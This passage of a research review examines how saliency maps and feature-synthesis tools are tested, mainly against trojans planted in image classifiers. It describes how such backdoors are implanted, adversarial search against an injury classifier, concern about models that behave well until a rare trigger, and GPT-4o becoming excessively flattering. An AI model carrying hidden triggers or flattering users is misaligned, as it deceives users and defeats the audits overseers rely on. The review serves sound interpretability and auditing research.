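Random maps match the correct one surprisingly well, given that Adebayo and colleagues measured an SSIM of less than 0.001 between random images. The scale of the values in the maps may explain the difference. Under the SSIM formula, unrelated maps with equal means score close to 0 if their variances are much larger than the constant C₂, and close to 1 if their variances are much smaller. An SSIM value therefore means little unless the experimenter also reports what random maps score under the same settings.

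The last column contains the measure that Cardozo and colleagues propose instead, which replaces the human user with a second neural network:

1. Train 100 networks with the fault and 100 without it.
2. Compute maps from 70 networks of each kind, and train a classifier to tell from a map whether its network is faulty.
3. Test the classifier on maps from the remaining 60 networks. Its accuracy is the Explainer Divergence Score.

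A score of 0.5 means the classifier found nothing useful. The ideal method scores below 1 because its maps are the same for faulty and normal networks when a picture shows an unaffected class and does not contain the fault.

Cardozo and colleagues then tested Integrated Gradients on two sets of simple computer-drawn shapes, with a small square, a stripe or faint noise as the spurious feature. The classifier was 72 to 83 percent accurate on flat shapes and 99 to 100 percent accurate on three-dimensional ones. On the three-dimensional shapes, it was at least 98 percent accurate even for pictures from unaffected classes that did not contain the spurious feature. The researchers saw no obvious sign in the saliency maps for those pictures that a person could have used.

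This shows that planting the fault changed the maps systematically, but not that the maps can reveal an unknown fault. The classifier learned from 140 networks, half of which had the fault it was meant to detect, and a developer with such a collection would already know what was wrong. The classifier also identifies only whether a network is faulty, not where in the picture the fault is, and it may be responding to some side effect of the altered training.

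Denain and Steinhardt (2022), in *Auditing Visualizations*, separated the task of detecting an abnormal network from that of identifying the inputs that set off its abnormal behaviour. They compared visualizations of normal networks with those of networks trained abnormally, for example with too much regularization (a restraint that keeps a network from fitting its training data too closely) or with planted trojans, whose triggers can also serve as ground truth for saliency maps. Existing methods detected networks that behaved very strangely but often missed subtler abnormalities. They also often failed to identify the inputs responsible, such as pictures containing a spurious feature. A developer needs those inputs to repair the network, since knowing that it is abnormal does not show what to change.

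## Sixteen saliency methods tested on planted trojans

Two research groups have tested widely available saliency methods using the triggers of planted trojans as the ground truth. Most of the maps did poorly in both studies, but the method that did best in one study came close to last in part of the other.

### How to plant a trojan

Lin, Lee and Celik (2020), in *What Do You See?*, start with a network that already classifies photographs well and continue its training on partly falsified data:

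1. Pick a fixed share of the training images at random.
2. Stamp the trigger on each of them. If Δ is the trigger's pattern and M is a mask that is 1 where the trigger goes and 0 elsewhere, the stamped image is x′ = (1 − M)·x + M·Δ.
3. Change the labels of the stamped images to a target label, such as "tench", a kind of fish.
4. Train the network on the stamped and the normal images together.

The network learns to output "tench" for any image containing the trigger and otherwise behaves almost as before. An experimenter can then run the same photograph with and without the trigger. The two versions differ only in the pixels under the mask, so if the output changes from "harvester" to "tench", those pixels must be responsible. The mask therefore serves as the correct saliency map.

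### Seven methods on 36 networks

Lin and colleagues planted trojans in 36 image classifiers built on VGG-16, ResNet-50 and AlexNet. Half had one target label and a grey square as the trigger. The square was 20, 40 or 60 pixels wide and sat either in the bottom right corner or at a random position. The other 18 had eight target labels each, with triggers that differed in colour, shape or texture.

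To score a map, Lin and colleagues ran an edge detector over it and drew the smallest box B′ that contained all the edges. They compared this with the box B around the real trigger:

overlap = area(B ∩ B′) / area(B ∪ B′)

They also replaced everything inside B′ with the original photograph and counted how often the network returned to the right answer, which they call the recovering rate. These are the results for ResNet-50 with a grey square at a random position:

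| Method | Overlap, 20 px | Overlap, 40 px | Overlap, 60 px | Recovering rate, 20 px | Recovering rate, 40 px | Recovering rate, 60 px |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.17 | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.47 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
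| Occlusion | 0.68 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.92 | 0.32 | 0.15 |
| Feature ablation | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| LIME | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.69 |

Feature ablation resembles occlusion but divides the picture into fixed groups of pixels instead of sliding a window across it.

The two scores can differ widely. Grad-CAM's overlap for the smallest trigger, which is 20 pixels wide, is 0.17. A box 48 pixels wide that contained the whole trigger would get the same score, since 20²/48² ≈ 0.17. Restoring every pixel in such a box removes the trigger, so the recovering rate is nearly perfect even though the map is imprecise.

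Lin and colleagues conclude that LIME is the only one of the seven methods that can uncover the whole trigger. LIME had the best recovering rate on 8 of the 18 networks with one target and on 14 of the 18 with eight targets. But its overlap was mediocre, because it sometimes matched the trigger exactly and sometimes missed it altogether. No method had the best overlap on every network.

### Sixteen methods against an edge detector

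In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) focused mainly on tools that construct triggers from scratch, but they tested saliency methods first. They gave these methods a considerable advantage by supplying pictures that already contained the trigger.

The researchers trained a ResNet50 for two more passes through ImageNet, stamping a 64 × 64 pixel patch on one in every 3,000 images. Each patch showed a smiley, a clownfish, a green star or a strawberry. They varied its colours slightly, added noise, placed it at random and blurred its border so that the network could not simply learn to look for sharp edges. After training, the patches produced the target label on at least 80 percent of the source images, and the network's overall accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. They planted the same patch trojans in a VGG19. The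 benchmark also includes triggers that are not patches, but the saliency experiment did not use them.

The saliency methods came from Captum, a library of interpretability tools. Casper and colleagues count ten methods based on gradients, although they name only nine, and six that alter the input. They computed maps for 100 photographs with a trigger and measured the Pearson correlation, over all pixels, between each map and the trigger's mask. They did the same for an edge detector. The methods fell into three groups:

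- Occlusion was the only one that consistently beat the edge detector.
- The plain gradient, feature ablation, feature permutation, LIME and Shapley value sampling (an approximation of SHAP) beat it on average, but by modest amounts.
- The other ten, including Integrated Gradients, LRP, guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, did not beat it even on average.

Five of the six methods that alter the input therefore did better than the edge detector on average, but only one of the ten that use gradients did. The paper's summary, that 15 of the 16 methods fail to beat the edge detector consistently, is accurate but combines the second and third groups. Casper makes a stronger claim in his 2024 thesis, *Practical Diagnostic Tools for Deep Neural Networks*, that most of the methods consistently fail to identify trojans better than an edge detector.

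### How a blank image won

The first version of the paper, from February 2023, scored the same kind of maps differently. It used the L1 distance, which is the average absolute difference between a map and the mask. If the picture has N pixels and aᵢ is the map's score for pixel i,

L1 = (1/N) × [Σ_(i in the trigger) |1 − aᵢ| + Σ_(i elsewhere) |aᵢ|]

A lower distance is better. By this measure, most methods usually beat the edge detector, but all except occlusion almost always did worse than a blank image.

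The trigger fills 64² of the picture's 224² pixels, or 8.2 percent. A blank map is wrong by 1 on those pixels and by 0 everywhere else, so its distance is 0.082. A map that scores every trigger pixel 1 and every other pixel 0.1 shows the trigger clearly, but its distance is 0.1 × 0.918 = 0.092, worse than the blank map's. Its correlation with the mask is exactly 1, because a uniform background doesn't affect correlation.

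Under this formula, if the scores inside the trigger lie between 0 and 1, a map does better than the blank image only if more than half of its total absolute score falls inside the trigger. A map with 40 percent of its total there would do worse, even though 40 percent is about five times the trigger's share of the picture.

The next table gives scores for some artificial maps, assuming that the box used for Lin and colleagues' overlap fits the marked area exactly.

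| Artificial map | L1 distance (lower is better) | Correlation (higher is better) | Overlap (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | 0.082 | Undefined | 0 |
| 1 on the trigger, 0.1 elsewhere | 0.092 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 on a single trigger pixel, 0 elsewhere | 0.082 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| 1 on a two-pixel outline of the trigger, 0 elsewhere | 0.072 | 0.34 | 1.00 |
| 1 on a 100 × 100 square around the trigger, 0 elsewhere | 0.118 | 0.60 | 0.41 |

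The map with a single marked pixel beats the blank one by only 0.00002. The outline beats the large square on distance and overlap but loses on correlation.

Losing to a blank image is therefore very weak evidence that a saliency method cannot find a trojan. The comparison with the edge detector is better evidence, but its outcome also depends on the measure. Most methods beat the detector on distance, but only six did on average correlation. An edge detector marks outlines all over a photograph, which greatly increases its distance. On the project's website, which still describes the score as a distance, Casper and colleagues write that some methods beat the edge detector, "but not by much", and that the others are not necessarily useless.

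The correlation results support the narrower conclusion that most of these maps, as Captum produced them, matched the outline of a patch no better than a procedure that did not use the network. How much this counts against the methods depends on several assumptions.

### A faithful map may mark only part of the patch

The mask treats every pixel of the trigger as equally important, but a network that has learned to react to a smiley may use only its eyes. Lin and colleagues acknowledge this possibility in the version of their paper published in 2021, and therefore also measured the recovering rate.

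The effect on the correlation can be large. If the network uses a fraction s of the trigger's pixels, the trigger fills a fraction p of the picture, and the map marks exactly the pixels the network uses, the correlation with the full mask is

r = √[s(1 − p) / (1 − sp)]

With p = 0.082 and s = ¼, this is 0.48. A completely faithful map would then score lower than the 100 × 100 square in the table, which covers more than twice the area of the trigger.

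Some trojans also depend on more than the patch. The green star makes the network answer "orangutan" only if the photograph shows a wallet, and the strawberry makes it answer "goose" only if the photograph shows a red wolf. Casper and colleagues trained these conditions into the network by also stamping the patches on other pictures without changing their labels. A faithful map of the "orangutan" answer should therefore attribute it partly to the wallet, but this would be scored as an error when the map is compared with the mask.

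Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, object that Lin and colleagues' test does not guarantee that the trigger alone causes the change in the prediction, and that the overlap between regions is too insensitive a measure. They instead replace the pixels that a map ranks highest with the corresponding pixels from the clean photograph and check whether the network still gives the target label. A map that marks only the eyes of the smiley gets full credit if replacing the eyes is enough to correct the answer. Because the replacement pixels come from a real photograph, the altered picture is less likely to be out-of-distribution than one with grey or black holes.

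### Signs and default settings

Casper and colleagues used the Captum methods off the shelf, and the resulting maps ranged from −1 to 1. With signed scores, the correlation between a map and the trigger's mask can be low even when the map singles out the trigger. If half the trigger's pixels score 1, the other half score −1 and the rest of the picture scores 0, the correlation is 0, but taking absolute values first would make it 1.

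Yang and colleagues measured how much such choices matter by testing nine methods on trojaned ResNet-18 networks, using ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and a traffic-sign dataset. Methods based on plain gradients always did better with absolute values, while Integrated Gradients and its relatives depended less on them. Both groups also located triggers better when they explained the raw class score instead of the probability, but Grad-CAM did better with probabilities. With the settings that suited each group, the gradient and Integrated Gradients groups generally beat Grad-CAM and a related method. Yang and colleagues left out occlusion and LIME, partly because of how much computation they require, so the results do not show whether better settings would have let the other methods match occlusion.

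The baseline is another setting, and *Captum*, the paper that introduced the library, says users must choose it carefully. Lin and colleagues also used default settings and concede that other settings might have improved their results. Testing the defaults is useful to a developer who would run the methods the same way, but it doesn't show how well a method can perform with better settings.

### Why occlusion won one test and lost another

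The two studies contradict each other most clearly on large patches at random positions in a ResNet-50. Lin and colleagues used a trigger 60 pixels wide and found that Guided Grad-CAM had the best overlap (0.65) and occlusion the worst (0.11). Casper and colleagues found that occlusion was the best method for a trigger 64 pixels wide, and that Guided Grad-CAM did no better than the edge detector.

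One possible reason is the size of occlusion's window. The example in PyTorch's *Model Interpretability using Captum* uses a window of 45 × 45 pixels, moves it nine pixels at a time, and advises users to make it large enough to change the object's appearance. This window can completely hide a trigger 20 pixels wide, but it covers at most 2,025 of the 4,096 pixels in a 64 × 64 patch, or 49 percent. If the remaining half is enough to set off the trojan, the model still gives the wrong answer at every window position, and the map could be almost blank. A window as large as the patch would produce a solid bright area over the trigger, which would correlate closely with a square mask.

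Lin and colleagues blame the fixed steps of occlusion's window, which may not line up with a randomly placed trigger. That can't be the whole explanation, because on the same network occlusion had the best overlap of all seven methods for the smallest randomly placed trigger. On all three networks, its overlap with randomly placed triggers fell as the trigger grew.

A large square trigger therefore doesn't guarantee a good result for occlusion, but it can help if the window is also large and solid areas score higher, as they do with a correlation. Casper and colleagues do not report the window they used. They warn that occlusion is known to have trouble with small features, large features and sets of features, so it may not perform best on other faults.

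### Trojans and natural faults

A trojan usually creates a very strong link between the trigger and the wrong answer. Casper and colleagues point out that trojans may therefore be much easier to find than ordinary faults, which would make the poor results more worrying. But the strong link can also hinder methods that rely on gradients. If half a smiley already makes the network almost certain of "bullfrog", completing the smiley barely changes the output, and the gradient may be close to zero.

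Yang and colleagues varied the transparency of a watermark trigger and found that saliency methods did not locate the more visible versions better. They suggest that a network can learn a clear trigger without finely adjusting its weights. A trigger's visibility may therefore matter less for detecting it than for false alarms like those that Clark and colleagues found with watermarks.

In Casper and colleagues' benchmark, the planted faults most like natural ones are triggered by everyday objects. For example, they relabelled some photographs that already contained a fork as "cicada", without altering the pictures. A fork can appear at any size and angle, usually with plates and food that the network might also use. Nobody pasted the fork in, so there is no ready-made mask to compare a saliency map with, and the saliency experiment did not cover this kind of trigger.

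## The red-teaming critique and the benchmark of feature synthesis

When researchers tested saliency methods on planted trojans, they gave each method a photograph that already contained the trigger. A developer looking for an unknown fault usually has no such photograph. Stephen Casper considers this a more basic problem than the methods' low scores.

### The argument

Casper makes his case in a series of twelve forum posts, which starts with *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence (EIS) I* (2023), and in the 2023 trojan study by Casper and colleagues. The argument has four steps:

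1. Interpretability tools are valuable mainly because they might reveal failures that test data miss. A test set covers only the kinds of input it contains, and it may share the biases of the training data.
2. A saliency method explains the model's output on an input that the user supplies. It cannot reveal a failure caused by a feature that is missing from the user's data.
3. If the data do contain the feature, the user may learn just as much by looking directly at how the model handles those inputs.
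4. Researchers should therefore judge interpretability tools by whether they help people discover failures that nobody knew about.

Casper and colleagues trained a network to answer "cicada" when a photograph contains a fork. If the developer's test set has no forks, no saliency map of a test image can mark one. If it has some, the developer could notice the forks without any maps by looking through the pictures wrongly labelled "cicada". Casper said in a podcast interview with Daniel Filan that he is especially concerned about models that behave well until they receive a rare signal that testers would never think to try.

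The argument also responds to how researchers evaluate their own tools. Casper complains that many of them judge by intuition what an explanation means, while others invent their own measures and can choose ones that make their methods look good. He found four papers accepted at NeurIPS 2021, a large machine learning conference, with "interpretability" in the title, and in his view none tested its method on a task of practical value. Four papers are a very small sample, but the earlier disagreements between randomization and removal tests support the complaint that the choice of measure can decide the result.

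Casper thinks saliency maps have some use. In the interview with Filan, he gives the example of a rejected job applicant who wants to know whether a hiring system relied on the applicant's race. The disputed input is already known, so it doesn't matter that a saliency method can't find new inputs.

### Real faults that saliency maps exposed

Researchers have used saliency maps to find faults that nobody planted, which makes it possible to check parts of this argument.

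Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, examined two classifiers trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a widely used set of 9,963 photographs. One was a neural network and the other was an older kind of classifier based on Fisher vectors, which are statistical summaries of an image. Both recognized horses very accurately. The neural network's LRP maps marked the horse and rider, but the Fisher vector classifier's maps marked the lower left corner of some pictures. About a fifth of the horse photographs had a source tag in that corner, which the researchers who used the dataset had not noticed.

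Lapuschkin and colleagues confirmed the fault by altering the pictures. Cutting out the tag greatly lowered the score for "horse", and pasting it onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the answer from "car" to "horse".

This case counts against the idea that looking at the data works just as well. Anyone could have seen the tags, but the classifier's answers were right, so a list of its errors would not have led anyone to the tags. The Ferrari also shows that a saliency map can help with inputs the user doesn't have. The map explained only an existing photograph of a horse, but it suggested a hypothesis that correctly predicted the classifier's answer for a picture outside the dataset.

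LRP was among the methods that did not beat an edge detector in Casper and colleagues' trojan test. That test used different models and faults, but a method can evidently do poorly on it and still help someone find a real fault.

Inspecting maps one at a time is slow, so Lapuschkin and colleagues also developed SpRAy (short for "spectral relevance analysis"). It computes a map for every picture in a class and groups similar maps with a clustering algorithm, so that a person only needs to look at the groups. For horses, it found four:

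- maps that marked a horse and rider
- maps that marked the source tag in upright pictures
- maps that marked the source tag in wide pictures
- maps that marked hurdles and other surroundings of horse riding

SpRAy also exposed a fault in the neural network that the researchers had missed when they inspected maps from all 20 classes by eye. The network accepts only square images, so the software padded the borders of other photographs. A person browsing the original photographs would not have seen this padding. On aeroplane pictures it was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it as evidence of an aeroplane. Changing the padding strongly affected the output.

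In medicine, ordinary testing and saliency maps have helped to find faults in different ways. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks in the same way as several published systems for detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The negative examples were 112,120 X-rays from one American hospital, and the 408 positive ones came from figures in scientific papers and various websites. When the researchers tested the networks on X-rays from Spain, the networks lost half of their predictive performance.

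The saliency maps suggested what was causing the problem that the test had revealed. They often highlighted arrows, the edges of the image and laterality markers, which show the left or right side of the body. DeGrave and colleagues then swapped the laterality markers between positive and negative X-rays. This changed the output significantly more than swapping random patches of the same size.

The comparison with random patches matters because Clark and colleagues found that saliency maps can mark a conspicuous watermark whether or not the network has learned to use it. *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* reports maps that marked heart-monitor wires, tubes and annotations. It describes these only as possible shortcuts, and a stronger claim would need a similar experiment.

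DeGrave and colleagues also found that testing at new hospitals can miss shortcuts. In both of their datasets, patients were positioned differently in positive and negative X-rays, so a network that relied on positioning could still do well on the second dataset. This supports Casper's view that developers need more than test data, although saliency maps were among the tools that helped here.

The study also used a method close to feature synthesis. DeGrave and colleagues trained image-generating networks to make negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative. These networks also added or removed laterality markers and annotations, so saliency maps were not the only way to find the shortcut.

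Casper and colleagues acknowledge that saliency tools have helped people find bugs in language models, but only by guiding a search that starts from an existing text. One of their examples is Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*. They trained a classifier to reject continuations of a story in which a character is injured, and paid contractors to write injurious continuations that it would accept as safe. Some contractors used an interface with two aids:

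- It highlighted the words or parts of words with the largest gradients.
- Clicking on one opened a list of plausible replacements, sorted by how much each would lower the classifier's injury score.

With these aids, the average time to find a failure fell from 20 minutes to 13. For a classifier that Ziegler and colleagues had already retrained on earlier failures, it fell from 44 minutes to 26. The contractors were finding failures that nobody knew about, so this is the kind of evidence Casper asks for. But the experiment tested both aids together, and the list of replacements may account for most of the time saved, since it showed directly how each change would affect the score.

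Saliency maps can therefore help people find unknown faults. Casper's weaker claim is that simpler methods may often do as well. That claim remains open because neither the horse study nor the X-ray study included a group that looked for the fault without maps.

### How to construct a trigger

Feature synthesis starts with a behaviour, such as the answer "cicada", and constructs an input that causes it. The simplest version is feature visualization. It begins with a random image x and repeatedly adjusts it to raise the score of class c:

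maximize f_c(x) − λR(x)

R(x) is a penalty for images that look unnatural, and λ sets how strong the penalty is. An adversarial patch is a small picture δ that makes the network answer c when someone pastes it into other photographs. With p_c for the probability of class c, one way to write the goal is

maximize the average over x and t of log p_c(x with t(δ) pasted in) − λR(δ)

where x is now an ordinary photograph and t is a random change in the patch's position or appearance. Since the same patch has to work in many photographs, it can't depend on the details of one.

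Patches made by adjusting individual pixels are often hard to recognize. Casper had earlier helped develop robust feature-level adversaries, which use a generator, a network already trained to produce realistic images. The method adjusts values inside the generator instead of the pixels, so the patches are more likely to contain recognizable shapes and textures. Casper and colleagues added a version that retrains the generator, which lets it produce many different patches.

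Their other new method, SNAFUE ("search for natural adversarial features using embeddings"), looks for real pictures that have the same effect as a synthetic patch:

1. Construct ten synthetic patches that cause the wrong answer.
2. Run them and 265,457 small natural pictures through the network, and record the activations in its second-to-last layer.
3. Pick the 300 natural pictures whose activations are most similar to those of a synthetic patch, leaving out any that the network already associates with the wrong answer.
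4. Paste each of them into 50 photographs and keep the ten that most increase the network's confidence in the wrong answer.

The comparison in step 3 gives less weight to activations that vary a lot among the synthetic patches. If an activation has mean μ and standard deviation σ across the patches, its weight is 1 − σ/μ, or 0 if σ is larger than μ. An activation with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5 gets a weight of 0.75. One with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1.5 gets no weight, because the patches don't share it.

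Casper and colleagues also ran SNAFUE on a network without planted trojans. They knew of nine failures that people had discovered by hand in earlier studies, each caused by pasting one picture into another. SNAFUE found pictures that caused all nine, and it also found new failures. For example, pasting a cat into a photograph of an envelope could make the network label the image "carton".

Most of the successes were between similar classes. In a search over 5,000 pairs of similar classes, about 19 percent of the best pictures fooled the network on at least half the photographs. When Casper and colleagues tried to make the network mistake clothing for vehicles and other traffic objects, only one of 1,000 natural pictures worked.

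SNAFUE can return only pictures in its collection, and a generator is limited by what it learned from its training images. Casper concedes in the interview with Filan that a generator may not be much better at finding unusual triggers than the dataset it was trained on. His objection to saliency methods therefore applies to some extent to the best synthesis methods too, although they can combine familiar features in ways that no dataset contains.

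### Twelve trojans and a thousand participants

Casper and colleagues chose planted trojans as the test because looking for one resembles looking for a real bug. They used the four patch trojans from the saliency experiment, four natural feature trojans triggered by everyday objects such as a fork, and four style trojans triggered by the texture of the whole image. They changed the texture with a technique called style transfer.

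| Type | Triggers and the wrong answers they cause | How often the trigger works |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | Smiley: bullfrog; clownfish: albatross; green star: orangutan; strawberry: goose | 92–98% |
| Style | Jaguar fur: vizsla (a dog breed); elephant skin: ice cream; jelly beans: ruler; wood grain: capuchin | 82–100% |
| Natural feature | Fork: cicada; apple: bucket; sandwich: cellphone; donut: spoonbill | 31–43% |

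Like the green star and the strawberry, two of the style trojans work only in photographs of one class. The jelly bean texture, for example, makes the network answer "ruler" only when the picture shows a piggy bank.

Besides their two new methods, Casper and colleagues tested seven older ones:

- TABOR, which other researchers had designed to reconstruct small triggers
- adversarial patches
- robust feature-level adversaries
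- four versions of feature visualization

Some of the feature visualizations maximized the output for the wrong answer, and others maximized inner neurons closely associated with that output. The researchers represented the image either as a sum of waves or with a small network that computes the colour at each position.

Each method produced 100 images per trojan, and the researchers kept the ten that best met the method's own objective. They asked 1,000 people to identify each trojan's trigger from eight options, so random guessing would be right 12.5 percent of the time. Nine groups of 100 people each saw the images from one method, and a tenth group saw the images from all nine.

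People's average success rate did not exceed 50 percent with any single method. Robust feature-level adversaries, a new version of them, SNAFUE and one version of feature visualization did best. TABOR and the feature visualizations built from waves showed no convincing success. The group that saw all the images did slightly better than any other group, but the difference was not statistically significant.

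Nobody recognized the style triggers reliably with any method, which lowers the averages considerably. The best average was 49 percent. If people only guessed on the four style triggers, that average corresponds to about 67 percent on the other eight trojans.

Visualizing inner neurons worked less well than visualizing the output directly. To choose the neurons, Casper and colleagues doubled the activation of each neuron in the second-to-last layer and picked the ten that most increased the output for the wrong answer. They suggest that a network usually recognizes a trigger through a pattern across many neurons, and that many of the neurons they visualized responded to things unrelated to the trigger. The result suggests that studying a few parts of a network may not be enough to predict its behaviour, though it covers only one way of choosing those parts.

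They also tried replacing the participants with CLIP, a model that measures how well pictures match other pictures or descriptions. People did better than CLIP on the same multiple-choice questions and were more consistent.

### What the scores can and cannot show

Casper and colleagues conclude that synthesis methods achieve more than saliency methods with less information, because they don't need a picture of the trigger. That advantage is real, but the two sets of scores are not comparable, because the saliency experiment measured how well a map matched the outline of a patch, while the synthesis experiment measured whether people could name a trigger. The survey would have been far too easy with saliency maps, since participants could see the smiley in the photograph.

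In some ways, the survey was also easier than real debugging. The synthesis methods were aimed at the wrong answer that each trojan was designed to cause and, where it mattered, used photographs of the right class. A developer would not know which of 1,000 answers to investigate or have a list of eight possible triggers. As in the saliency experiment, the trojans may also be easier to find than natural faults.

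In other ways, the survey may underestimate the tools. The participants were online workers who received no explanation of how the methods worked. For the fork trojan, one method produced an image that looked like a pile of spaghetti in front of grey stripes. Participants chose "bowl", but Casper told Filan that he would probably have recognized the stripes as the tines of a fork. When he informally showed some of the images to colleagues, they usually identified about two out of four. He thinks the survey results are probably a lower bound on what the tools can do.

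The number of participants also limits the comparisons. With 100 people per method, the standard error for one trojan is at most √(0.5 × 0.5/100) = 0.05, so two methods could differ by up to about 14 percentage points on a single trojan by chance. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that the results may depend on the survey's design and the choice of 12 trojans. They say it is unclear how strongly failing the benchmark counts against a tool.

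Filan questioned the task itself. Most pictures that a network classifies as dogs are pictures of dogs, so there is little reason to expect a method that searches for the input with the highest "dog" score to produce a rare trigger instead. Casper thought this was a good point, and the same problem later caused trouble for an entry in a competition based on the benchmark.

### The 2024 competition

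Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*, describe two challenges. Entrants had to beat the previous best average of 49 percent on the original 12 trojans, and to identify four new natural feature triggers that the organizers kept secret. The report features four new methods:

- Prototype Generation, by Tagade and Rumbelow, is a form of feature visualization that also rewards variety among the images. The entrants found that maximizing the class score hid subtle features such as trojans behind the ordinary features of the class, as Filan had feared. They changed the goal, but the problem remained visible in their results.
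- TextCAVs, by Nicolson, produces words instead of pictures.
- FEUD, by Moore and colleagues, constructs a rough trigger, describes it with CLIP and then uses an image-generating model to make it more realistic.
- RFLA-Gen2, by Yun and colleagues, improves on Casper's retrained generator. It discourages patches that resemble the wrong answer itself, and looks for classes that the trojaned network confuses with that answer more than a normal network does.

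TextCAVs translates a word such as "fork" into a direction v in the network's internal activations a. It then measures how quickly the score for class c rises when the activations move in that direction:

sensitivity = v · ∇ₐf_c(a)

Nicolson compared this number between the trojaned network and a normal one. If "fork" raises the score for "cicada" only in the trojaned network, it is probably related to the trigger. TextCAVs can test any word without example pictures, but someone has to choose which words to test. Nicolson had a language model suggest words related to each of the 1,000 classes.

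RFLA-Gen2 set a new record on the original trojans. For the secret ones, the teams had to name the trigger without multiple-choice options, and a fifth team entered using SNAFUE. These were their guesses, with the wrong answer that each trigger caused:

| Entry | Spoon (lawn mower) | Carrot (drum) | Chair (coho salmon) | Potted plant (punching bag) | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNAFUE | Spoon | Barrel | White dog | Boxing gloves | 1 |
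| Prototype Generation | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Christmas tree | 3 |
| FEUD | Spoon | Basket | Chair | Potted plant | 3 |
| TextCAVs | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Potted plant | 4 |
| RFLA-Gen2 | Wooden spoon | Carrot | Chair | Flowerpot | 4 |

These results are better evidence of practical value than the survey, because experts used their own tools and had no list to choose from. The secret trojans were also fairly weak. A chair produced the answer "coho salmon" only 17.6 percent of the time, yet four of the five teams found that trojan. Synthesis methods can therefore find weaker links than the very strong ones that trojans usually create.

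However, the organizers mention revealing only the triggers after the competition, so the teams probably knew which wrong answers to investigate. Both teams that found all four triggers also compared the trojaned network with a normal one, and developers rarely have a normal version of their network.

Across the original study and the competition, several methods helped people recognize all the patch and natural feature triggers, but the style triggers remained unsolved. Casper, Yun and colleagues suggest that current tools may be unable to reconstruct style triggers, or that online workers find a texture such as elephant skin too hard to recognize in the images.

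### Interpretability as basic science

Some researchers reject the demand that interpretability tools already be useful. In a reply to Casper's first post, Ryan Greenblatt, who worked at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, pointed out that a good plan may depend on components that don't exist yet. Neel Nanda, another interpretability researcher, gave the example of superposition, in which a network stores many concepts in overlapping combinations of neurons. Nanda thinks researchers must understand superposition before they can properly analyse how language models work internally. A benchmark could make such research look worthless for years, even if later tools depended on it.

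Greenblatt distinguished this from research based only on a vague sense that understanding must help somehow. He thought such research was common and worried that it could waste a lot of effort because nobody can tell whether it is on track, but he was not sure it was a bad bet. In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a forum debate about working out a network's internal mechanisms, one sceptic judged the current work far from useful but granted that a new field can become useful gradually and that it is hard to be confident it will fail.

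*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) gives a broader defence. Christopher Potts compares AI researchers who see no need for theory to epidemiologists who see no need for genetics. He also lists practical results. Zeiler and Fergus, who introduced occlusion, used another of their visualization methods to find a better ImageNet classifier. The discovery of "induction heads", a mechanism inside language models, led to improved designs for another type of model.

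These examples show that studying a model can lead to improvements, but most concern performance rather than finding failures. Potts concedes that, as of August 2025, he had no convincing success story for interpretability in AI safety. He gives the example of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that became excessively flattering. As far as the public knows, people found the problem by observing the model's behaviour and fixed it without analysing its internals.

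Casper accepts that basic research is valuable and told Filan that the field needs both basic and practical work. He wants more practical work because powerful AI may arrive soon, most interpretability research in the AI safety community already focuses on basic understanding, and practical tests show more clearly whether the field is making progress. He added that people had made similar promises about basic research since about 2017 without, in his view, any remarkable results.

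The disagreement is therefore mostly about how long to wait for practical results and what to count as progress in the meantime. Benchmarks can't settle how long to give a young science, but researchers who claim that a tool already finds faults should test it on benchmarks. Potts says that if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely on large teams of people and AI systems to search for failures in the near term. He would also invest seriously in interpretability for the long term, because he expects behavioural tests to become inadequate as the stakes rise.

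## Whether saliency maps help people judge a model

Even a faithful saliency map may not help the person looking at it. In experiments, saliency maps have sometimes helped participants predict what a network would do, especially when knowing which parts of the input mattered was enough to work out the network's rule. The maps have helped less when a person and a network make decisions together, and they can make wrong answers more convincing.

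### Two designs and the controls they need

In a prediction experiment, participants study examples of a model's inputs and outputs and then predict its output on new inputs. If maps help, participants who studied the examples with maps should predict better than those who studied the same examples without them. In a joint-decision experiment, participants see an input and the model's answer, with or without a map, and decide whether to accept the answer. The score is the accuracy of their decisions.

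An experiment that asks people to predict a model's output should not show them maps of the test inputs, because a map can give away the output. If the model is usually right, participants can also do well by naming the correct label, so the model should get half of the test inputs wrong. A control group that sees maps made without the model shows whether any coloured overlay would help, for instance by holding people's attention.

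The most important control in a joint-decision experiment is a group that sees only the model's prediction. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review of studies with clinicians, describes a test with 35 neurosurgeons. They were right 82.5 percent of the time on their own, 87.7 percent with an AI's prediction, and 88.5 percent with the prediction and a SmoothGrad map. The prediction alone accounted for 5.2 of the 6 percentage points gained. Without the prediction-only condition, the whole gain might have been credited to the map. When the explanations prompted the surgeons to change a decision, 31 percent of the changes were wrong.

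*Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports a more impressive result that is harder to interpret. Three radiologists read 912 CT images without Grad-CAM and then again with it, and their accuracy rose from 96.7 to 99.9 percent. Some of the gain may have come from seeing the same images twice, or from clues in the heat maps about the network's answer.

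Another useful control is to show people similar training examples instead of a map, which tests whether a simpler aid works as well.

### Predicting the model's output

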